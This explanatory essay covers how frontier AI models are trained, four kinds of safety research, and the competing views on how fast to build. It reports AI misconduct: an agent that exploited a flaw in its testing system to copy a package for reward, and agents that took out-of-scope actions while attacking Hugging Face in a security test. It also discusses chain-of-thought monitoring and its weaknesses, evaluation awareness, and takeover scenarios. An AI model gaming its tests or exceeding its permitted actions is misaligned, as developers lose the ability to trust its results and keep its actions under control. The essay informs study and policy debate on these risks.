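# The push to build more powerful AI, and whether safety research can keep up

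## How AI systems are built and what safety research has to do

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train these models and sell access to them. Frontier models can write software, solve graduate-level science problems and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Nobody, including their developers, can fully explain how they do it. Companies and governments still have strong reasons to keep building more capable models, and people in and around the field disagree about how fast they should do so. Much of the disagreement is about safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, to understand and test them, and to limit the harm they can do.

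### Training, release and use

A frontier model learns from examples, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. What it learns is stored in its parameters (or weights), the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. A training program adjusts these numbers slightly, an enormous number of times, to reduce the model's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers might learn to detect edges and its deeper layers faces, though nobody programmed it to detect either.

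Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers collect text and other data, much of it from the internet, filter it, and train the model to predict it one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that did. To predict chemistry textbooks well, a model has to learn a good deal of chemistry. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

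The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the results, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The scores can come from people who compare answers, from automatic checks (whether a program runs, whether a sum is right), or from another AI model that compares the behaviour with a written set of principles. Developers have used this stage to get models to write out their reasoning at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that answered straight away said "sugar cube" and confidently defended it, while a model that wrote out its reasoning tried a pencil and a candle before it settled on the bean.

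Finally, the company adds other software around the model and puts the system to use. If that software gives the model tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and lets it plan and act repeatedly towards a goal, the system is an agent. Companies also run new models internally, sometimes well before the public sees them, and outsiders have little view of this use.

Developers choose the data, the scoring, the amount of compute (the calculation used to train or run a model, and the hardware that supplies it) and when to stop. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to a company post that Fortune (2026) reported. Developers do not write the behaviour itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI in *An Alien Mind* as "grown more than designed". Training sometimes produces behaviour that developers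 did not want. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown vulnerability in the testing system, used it to reach the original package, copied that into its submission and received a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as its designers intended.

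### Scaling and perplexity

Scaling means making models more capable by using more compute, data and parameters in training. Pachocki dates OpenAI's commitment to scaling to around 2017, when several of its research projects kept improving as they received more compute. He regards the new algorithms since then largely as discoveries along the same path, and adds that good algorithmic ideas tend to come to those who have the compute to find them. He has an interest in this view, since his company has staked a great deal on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is broadly compatible with his account, but adds that since early 2025 the gains have come less from larger pretraining runs and more from later training and from letting models work longer on each answer. Those methods also use compute, so capability still rises with spending.

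The relation holds for developers at the frontier, but catching up to them can be far cheaper. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one reported case in which this fine-tuning cost about $10,000, compared with hundreds of millions of dollars to develop a leading system from scratch. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it spreads capability without directly raising the highest level.

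Developers need a number that tells them whether pretraining is working, and the usual one is the average prediction loss. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take its natural logarithm, and reverse the sign. The average over all *T* tokens is the loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The unit of loss is nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, e^L, and lower is better. A loss of 2.0 nats gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) interprets as a model behaving as if it chose uniformly among about seven tokens at every step. Neither number can fall indefinitely. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same training objective, explains that the loss has a floor equal to the unpredictability of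 the data. For example, even a perfect model of English could not predict with certainty which name a novelist will give to the next character.

Perplexity, a useful summary of how well a model predicts, has come up as a possible yardstick for regulation. But it doesn't show how the model arrives at its predictions or what the model will do once it has tools and a goal. It is also an unreliable guide to particular skills, which sometimes appear without warning as models grow.

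### Four kinds of safety research

Safety researchers work at different points in this process. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) separates attempts to make a system safe through its training and design, such as alignment, from controls that limit the damage when the training has not fully worked, such as monitoring and testing for dangerous abilities. Interpretability can help with either.

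Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations it was not trained on. One concrete but difficult task is to train an agent to report failure when it cannot solve a problem within the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that included problems with no known solution. Pachocki points out that the agents respected one limit, against tricking people into giving them access, but took other actions that were plainly out of scope. Their training carried over only partly to the new situation.

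He describes two current methods of alignment training, each with a weakness. Developers can reward good conduct during reinforcement learning, which works well in the average case but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covered. Or they can try to draw out the decent conduct a model has already absorbed from human writing, for instance with specially made training texts. Further training on very hard goals may then undo that conduct, as the model learns to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever earns the reward.

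Researchers in interpretability study what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared the aim to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's inner workings. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes an exercise in which researchers used interpretability tools to help diagnose a flaw that colleagues had deliberately planted in a model. The exercise is a good test of the tools because the right answer is known. It is harder to establish whether the tools would catch a flaw that nobody planted and nobody knows to look for.

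Monitoring means watching what a model writes and does while it works. In a typical case, a second model reads an agent's chain of thought and raises an alarm if the agent starts to plan an attack on the system that scores it. Pachocki explains that this might work because a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning if training rewards only the outcome and never the reasoning itself. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model mainly so that no one would later feel pressure to train it into something more presentable. The protection depends on developers continuing not to train on the reasoning, and it doesn't cover anything a model can do without writing its reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, calls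 the opportunity "new and fragile" in its subtitle.

The remaining kind is testing for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Evaluators might check whether a model gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give such help. These tests can show that an ability is present much more easily than they can show that one is absent. They are even less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness and now see more often.

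None of these methods is dependable enough on its own, so developers combine them. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, with safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that one failure does less harm.

### Work that needs a model, and work that does not

Some safety research cannot begin until there is a model to do it on. For example, nobody could monitor a chain of thought before models produced one. Pachocki uses that case, along with reinforcement learning from human feedback, to argue that progress in safety has generally been tied to progress in AI as a whole. Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that his company's safety work depended in large part on access to frontier technology. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 for the sake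 of alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models of the time could not deceive or act coherently in the world. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

This argument has some merit, though it is also convenient for a company that wants to stay at the frontier, and it does not apply to all safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the technical field to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei co-wrote. The 2016 paper named five problems, including reward hacking, years before any agent exploited a flaw in its own test to copy a software package. Naming reward hacking did not solve it, but researchers could foresee it without today's models.

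Developers can also do much of the engineering before they train a new model. Kumari reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and stronger controls over its model weights. A developer can build such safeguards in advance, decide which test results would stop a release, and practise interpretability on smaller models that already exist. But it cannot find out in advance how the new model will actually behave.

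That last part has to be repeated with every generation. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* on the grounds that safety progress takes time, and developers need enough of it at each stage to make the next stage safe. On this view, extensive findings about the previous model help but do not replace time spent studying the current one.

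### Capability and understanding

A company can make an AI system considerably more capable by ordering more chips and training for longer, without understanding why the system behaves as it does or being able to predict what it will do in untested circumstances. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as the systems improve. He adds that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

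Understanding AI systems may be harder to speed up with money because some of the steps have to happen in order. A team that finds a fault has to explain it, test the explanation, change the training, and check that the fault is gone and has not just moved. A second team cannot do the later steps until the first has finished the earlier ones. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises as an open question whether alignment might need 10 to 30 years of such serial research, and nobody has a measurement that would settle it.

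Money can speed up safety research too, because safety researchers also need compute and a richer laboratory can run more of their experiments at once. AI systems also do a growing share of research, and Carlsmith thinks that automated work on alignment could help a lot. But the same automation speeds up work on capability, so its effect on the gap depends on which of the two gains more. Pachocki observes that current algorithms generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. This is discouraging for safety, because it is easier to measure whether a program passes its tests than whether a model would behave well in a situation that nobody has thought of.

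Capability and understanding can therefore advance at different rates, and the dispute over pace is about what to do if capability advances faster. Commercial competition discourages waiting, because a company that holds a model back for further study may lose customers and staff to a rival that does not. So does the fear that a hostile state will build the most powerful systems first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing development but gives that fear as a reason not to stop it.

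## Four views on how fast to build

Amodei's position, that developers should slow down but not stop, is one of four main views on how fast to build AI. Others want to build as quickly as possible, want to stop, or think AI companies' warnings get too much deference. The groups overlap. In 2023, for example, OpenAI published one of the standard arguments for learning by releasing AI systems, and by late 2026 its leaders were calling for limits. It helps to break each view into premises, because people who reject its conclusion often accept all but one or two of them.

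### Build without a brake

The case for speed starts from the harm done by delay. If AI can bring a treatment forward by five years, a five-year delay means the deaths of patients whom the treatment would have saved in the meantime. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". People who want to slow down accept much of this argument. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

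The full argument has four premises:

1. More capable AI will bring very large benefits in health, science and income, and every year of delay forgoes some of them.
2. AI becomes safer through use, because developers find faults by releasing systems and then correct them.
3. Rival countries, above all China, will keep building, so a country that slows down will lose economic and military ground.
4. Existing law and ordinary commercial caution can deal with the harms that arise along the way.

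If all four hold, governments should clear obstacles out of the developers' way and leave the pace to companies and their customers.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argues that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so nobody can plan all the safeguards in advance, and it is better to release weaker systems one after another and learn from each while the stakes are relatively low. A company that kept its system in the laboratory until it was very powerful might have only "one shot to get it right". Gradual release would also give governments and the economy time to adapt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* repeats the case for gradual release and adds that safe AGI requires tests in the real world as well as laboratory experiments.

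In the 2023 essay, OpenAI still predicted that later decisions would take "more caution than many users would like". But people who want fewer restrictions than OpenAI does can use the same premise. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, offered a stronger version in a podcast interview with Joe Rogan in December 2025. He argued that much of AI's added power had gone into getting systems to reason, look things up and check their answers, much as a modern car uses some of its extra power for better handling. On this account, capability and safety are largely the same thing. Huang's company also sells the chips that a faster build-out needs. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), he resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board on his behalf.

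The Trump administration has put more weight on national rivalry. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and that July the administration titled its AI action plan *Winning the Race*. But it does support some safeguards. Trump issued an executive order on AI in 2026, though Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted it to go further and make testing mandatory. Later that year the White House reached an accord with AI companies that, as Amodei notes, recommended outside evaluators of roughly the kind he had proposed.

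Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in a July 2025 letter titled *Personal Superintelligence* that individuals should hold the power that very capable AI confers and direct it towards their own goals. He contrasted this with centrally controlled systems that automate all valuable work. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. Zuckerberg acknowledged that it would raise new safety problems, so the letter is more a case for building quickly and distributing widely than for building without any precautions.

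Each premise has its opponents. *AI as Normal Technology*, discussed below, questions how soon the benefits would arrive (premise 1). Those who want to stop development deny that use makes AI safe enough (premise 2), because they think the first serious failure might leave no chance to recover. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the premise about rival countries (premise 3). It rejects the idea that the United States must stay ahead of China, which it attributes to Amodei as well as to Washington. Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI deny that ordinary law and caution are enough (premise 4).

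### Build at the frontier, but pace it

Pacing means limiting the rate of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Within a few months, the people who run or direct research at the leading companies had adopted the idea, though not always the same version of it. Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing about a week later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei within days, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing". Amodei published his second essay at the end of November, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a joint essay the same day.

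Their common argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The benefits of AI are worth pursuing, and careful developers can make the risks very small.
2. Capability has started to rise faster than developers can align, understand and monitor their systems.
3. Developers can now make good use of extra time, because current models show the problems that they need to study.
4. A careful developer that simply dropped out would leave the frontier to less careful companies or to authoritarian states.

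So developers should stay at the frontier and go more slowly, together if they can.

#### Amodei's argument

Amodei relies heavily on the first of these premises. In his November essay he argues that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed, but depends on what developers do. Whether people can misuse a model to build a weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. *How* to build AI therefore matters to him as much as *whether* to build it. He also argues that a careful company can influence the others, because staff and customers reward good practice and rivals copy it.

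In 2023, Amodei saw no point in slowing down, but two developments in the summer of 2026 changed his mind: the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. He believes that recursive self-improvement has drastically sped up progress and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He estimates that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. The extra time would also give the public more say in how society uses the technology.

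Under Amodei's pacing, training would continue, but companies would take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

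#### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki is gloomier about the current state of alignment. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports his view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes and expects that voluntary slowdowns will become more common until the industry has shared safety standards. He also worries that power could become concentrated if a few people with large computers can do work that once took thousands of experts.

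Pachocki's concern dates back to at least mid-2023. He recalls spending a night at the office with a colleague after they saw the first results that convinced them they could scale the training of reasoning models. They thought about how they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime, and about how to alert other people. He now strongly expects progress to continue into recursive self-improvement.

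He thinks researchers can steer AI development away from that outcome. OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research, he says, but it gives that a lower priority because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. The plan is to have AI systems do much of the work of making later AI systems safe, so the development he fears most is closely related to the one he is relying on. The two were close together at OpenAI that week, when *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's claim that its agents did three days of work for every one that its human researchers did. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the field closely, objects that competition is pushing companies towards the more dangerous branch of research, and would rather see AI get better at mathematics or medicine and worse at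 improving itself.

Pachocki recommends strengthening alignment and monitoring while coordinating a slowdown where confidence in them is lacking. Kumari summarises the principle as developing AI as fast as that confidence allows. In Mowshowitz's reading, the main reason Pachocki still gives for scaling is defence, since people will need capable AI to protect computer systems from other capable AI.

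#### Altman and Brockman's argument

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Altman and Brockman think that commercial competition drives progress and prevents one company from gaining too much power. They also consider countries' growing stake in the most capable systems. But they argue that people should keep control of their own future, and that this justifies limits that neither commercial nor national interests would produce.

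They therefore want limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. People might be unable to follow what it was doing, or might gradually leave every important decision to it, even if it never disobeyed anyone. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Altman expects that monitoring and alignment will be the practical constraint for now, and that the question of how much smarter than people AI should be will come soon afterwards. He and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control.

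If alignment research suddenly caught up, Amodei would lose much of his reason for slowing down, but Altman and Brockman would still want a limit.

The difference became a public quarrel in November 2026. Altman told an interviewer that he did not want to be a Labrador, a well-kept pet with no say in its future. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and Brockman strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept such a handover either. Amodei replied that it was absurd to attribute the idea to him. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) reports his complaint that certain AI chiefs repeat slogans about human control and change nothing in their products. He also conceded that it would not be safe to let Anthropic's model, Claude,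 design its successors alone, but did not say where the limit should lie. Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) adds that Amodei distinguishes between automating a task, such as writing a whole program, and giving AI authority over society. He says the companies sell similar products and none of them yet knows exactly where to draw the line.

#### Law or agreement between developers

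The supporters of pacing differ most on how much they need the law. Anthropic had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose more about their safety practices, but in a June 2026 essay Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted regulators to treat frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, with required technical tests. In September he proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on the rate of progress, and warned that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to hold back new models might violate it. By November he was outlining a federal law.

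In September, Altman said that companies do not need "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin giving the public confidence in their conduct, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He pointed out that companies' older safety policies mostly governed the release of finished models, while some of the danger now arises during development. A company can write a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, without outside help. OpenAI had started to write one before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to raise capability substantially. Altman welcomed a federal framework, but thought that OpenAI needed government help most clearly with international coordination.

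Pachocki's view falls in between. He thinks the voluntary policies of OpenAI and Anthropic may have to become widely mandated standards, with auditors, governments or international bodies checking compliance. The essay by Altman and Brockman gives one reason a company might want this. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. OpenAI's *our principles* also anticipates periods in which the company will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before it proceeds.

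Amodei and Altman disagree less than the slogans suggest. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators before any law required them, and Altman does not oppose legislation. But Amodei thinks voluntary measures are a start and that only law can hold every company to them, while Altman and Brockman present shared standards between developers as the natural next step.

### Stop until the systems are understood

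Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, stated the case for stopping in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title is meant literally. "It" is a superintelligence built with anything like current methods and current understanding. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems and do not choose their goals, so a system that behaves well in training may want something quite different.
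2. A superintelligence with different goals could defeat any human attempt to stop it, and would have no reason to keep people alive.
3. Developers would not get a second attempt, and methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first one that is strong enough to win.
4. A dangerous system built anywhere endangers people everywhere.

They conclude that governments should stop the race to superintelligence by international agreement, and enforce the stop.

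An analogy with evolution helps explain the first premise. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar is a source of energy. Once people had the technology, they made sweeteners such as sucralose, which taste sweet but provide almost no energy. That would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. Training rewards behaviour that looks good to developers, and the system acquires some drives that happened to produce such behaviour. Once it is powerful enough to have other options, it satisfies those drives in ways that nobody intended. Even without hating people, it could put the land, energy and materials they use to other purposes.

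The third premise separates Yudkowsky and Soares from most engineers, who learn from crashes. Aircraft became safe because investigators could study each wreck and change the next design. The two accept that researchers can learn a lot from weak AI systems. But they think a gap would remain between a system that could not take over if it tried and one that could, because researchers can run the real test only on a system that could take over. This contradicts the claim that use makes AI safe. It also undercuts the argument for pacing, since another year of study would leave developers facing the same untested step.

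MIRI's researchers drafted a treaty based on this conclusion in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, monitor large collections of AI chips, and restrict research that would let people get around the cap. The treaty would allow people to keep using existing AI systems.

Other people want to stop without accepting that disaster is nearly certain. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. The signatories ranged from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. They did not have to agree on how likely extinction was to believe that nobody has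 yet shown superintelligence to be safe, and that people who would bear the risk should be able to refuse it. The requirement for public buy-in would still apply if researchers solved the technical problem.

In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) quotes Casar's reply to Amodei's November essay: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Like the *Statement*, Casar's bill would not restrict other AI.

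In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz reaches a similar position by a different argument. He grants for the sake of argument that developers manage to align a superintelligence. People would then face very strong pressure to hand decisions over to it. He has seen no good plan for resisting that pressure, and saying that a handover is not the plan doesn't explain how to avoid one. He thinks it makes little sense to keep trying to build superintelligence if nobody can describe a good outcome even in this favourable case.

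#### Pacing and stopping compared

Leaders who favour pacing have made statements that sound much like support for a stop. Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree to that rule, but they would say no developer can make such a case today.

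The disagreement is partly about who has the burden of proof. Amodei assumes that AI can be developed safely until he sees reason to think otherwise, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume that developing it will be lethal until somebody shows how to do it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds that Amodei does not explain in his essay why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would notice if it could not.

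Amodei says that stopping is infeasible, because authoritarian states would carry on, and that it is undesirable. Mowshowitz also wants him to separate these two objections, which usually come together. He wants to know whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company verifiably stopped at the same time, a question the writer Scott Alexander had also wanted answered. If Amodei would, the dispute is about diplomacy and enforcement. If he wouldn't, as Mowshowitz suspects, he must think that the benefits and his confidence in safe development justify going on even without a rival to worry about.

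People can also agree on the size of the danger but respond differently. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment testing of Claude at Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade at more than 10 per cent, Exame reports. The same month, his colleague Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the AI industry because he thought the companies were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself.

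### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that both the hopes and the fears rest on a mistake about how technology changes the world. They set out the alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they do not mean minor, since electricity and the internet are normal technologies in their sense. Their argument, somewhat compressed, is this:

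1. A better AI method changes little until people build products on it, and organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them.
2. These later steps usually take years or decades, and they go most slowly where mistakes are most costly.
3. A system's capability is different from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do and connect it to.
4. People can therefore control AI largely with methods they already use for other technologies, and have time to improve them.

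Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place. The large gains came when they redesigned the factory around many small motors, which took decades and required new buildings, new ways of organising work and differently trained workers. Their more recent example is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own checks, but when researchers studied it in a hospital, it missed about two thirds of the cases. Failures like that rightly make hospitals cautious, which slows adoption.

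Yudkowsky and Soares's second premise, that a superintelligence could defeat people, assumes that enough intelligence brings enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, and reply that a company deploying an agent can restrict its permissions, log its actions, and require a person to approve important ones. They add that the company has commercial reasons to do so when a runaway system would cost it money. They also doubt that making the model itself safe can ever be enough. A model that writes a polite email cannot detect whether the sender will use it for fraud, so email filters and banks have to provide some of the defence.

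They recommend resilience, meaning strengthening society's ability to prevent and absorb many kinds of harm. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies, since this would concentrate power and leave everyone else dependent on those companies' precautions. They therefore disagree with people who want to stop development. They agree in part with people who want to build without restraint, but they expect the benefits to arrive more slowly and support regulation of particular uses. Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, is more dismissive about the distant future and told Exame that superintelligence is still fiction.

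Their opponents can accept that hospitals and factories adopt technology slowly, but they argue that AI could become dangerous before it is widely adopted. An agent that can break into computer systems could attack organizations that don't use AI, and AI companies can use their own models for research without persuading any other industry to adopt them.

### Leading firms should not set the pace

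A different objection concerns who makes the rules. It is compatible with thinking that AI is extremely dangerous, and several of the people who make it do think so. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, gives the fullest version in Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. His argument comes down to four claims:

1. Unrestrained commercial competition over AI is likely to end badly.
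2. A leading company that helps to write the rules will favour rules that it already meets and that suit it better than its rivals.
3. Outside evaluators who have no legal authority will come to depend on the companies they assess.
4. Governments should therefore set the rules and enforce them, with penalties.

Economists call the danger in the second claim regulatory capture, in which an agency or a set of rules ends up serving the industry it is supposed to restrain. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and agrees with him about commercial incentives, and he does not accuse Amodei of insincerity. But Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks the three steps proposed in the September essay all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got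 in its way. Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, had recently argued that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Karpf cites this as an example of enforcement that does not require industry to ask for it.

Karpf is most specific about embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access to a developer as an employee. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, and he asks who would pay the AI evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a similar amount, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much for the same work, they will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf thinks the arrangement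 would resemble Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron, which failed to stop its fraud, more than banking after 2008. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluation group Amodei names as an example, is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it.

Others on the left and the right have taken up parts of this view. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, accuses the company of making pious claims about preventing an AI apocalypse while its stock-market listing and the speed of its work bring one closer. Anthropic gives this charge some support in its prospectus, where it tells investors that each version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next. On the right, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier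 company, and reports that they were received coolly outside Anthropic. OpenAI is open to a similar charge, since the Tribune, citing the Washington Post, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing more advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

#### The reply to the charge of capture

Amodei's November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, contains an answer to Karpf, though Amodei does not name him. Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states remain free to pass stricter ones. He does not want compliance with that law to protect a company from lawsuits when it has failed to take reasonable care. He says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His outline would also let the government block a model it considered unsafe, including one of Anthropic's. A company that wanted comfortable rules would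 normally ask instead for a single federal standard that overrides state laws and limits its liability.

A more general reply is that people with something to gain from a claim can still be right, and that the evidence for rapid progress or poor alignment has to be judged separately from Anthropic's financial interests. Amodei maintains that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

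This leaves Karpf's practical questions about staffing and enforcement open, and some of Amodei's allies share them. Mowshowitz supports both the floor and the liability rules, but wants to know who would audit the companies' risk assessments and decide whether they are good enough. He points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He also believes the companies have given embedded evaluators less access than they first promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

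### Where the views part

| Question | Build without a brake | Pace the frontier | Stop | AI as normal technology | Leading firms should not set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How great is the danger of losing control? | Manageable as problems appear | Serious, but careful work can make it very small | Too great to accept on present knowledge | Small, because capability alone does not give a system power | Opinions differ; Karpf takes the risks seriously |
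| Does building more capable AI help to make it safe? | Yes, through use | Yes, if safety work keeps up | Not enough, because the first uncontrollable system allows no second try | Safety depends mainly on how people deploy it | Not without outside enforcement |
| Who should decide the pace? | Companies and their customers | Developers and governments; supporters differ on how much must be law | Governments, by treaty or ban | No central limit; regulators oversee particular uses | Governments, independently of the leading firms |
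| What if a rival country does not slow down? | Keep ahead of it | Slow down within the existing lead and seek agreement | Bring it into a binding agreement | Speed of adoption matters more than inventing a system first | No common position |

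## Why commercial incentives push development forward

Most of these views depend partly on how much a company loses by slowing down. That loss has been easier to estimate since October 2026, because Anthropic published a prospectus before listing its shares on Nasdaq. Anthropic is more exposed to such a loss than some of its rivals. As Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* points out, substantially all of its revenue comes from AI, while Google and Meta also have large advertising businesses.

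### Revenue follows the newest model

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter, an annualized rate of roughly $68 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the annualized rate in May was $47 billion.

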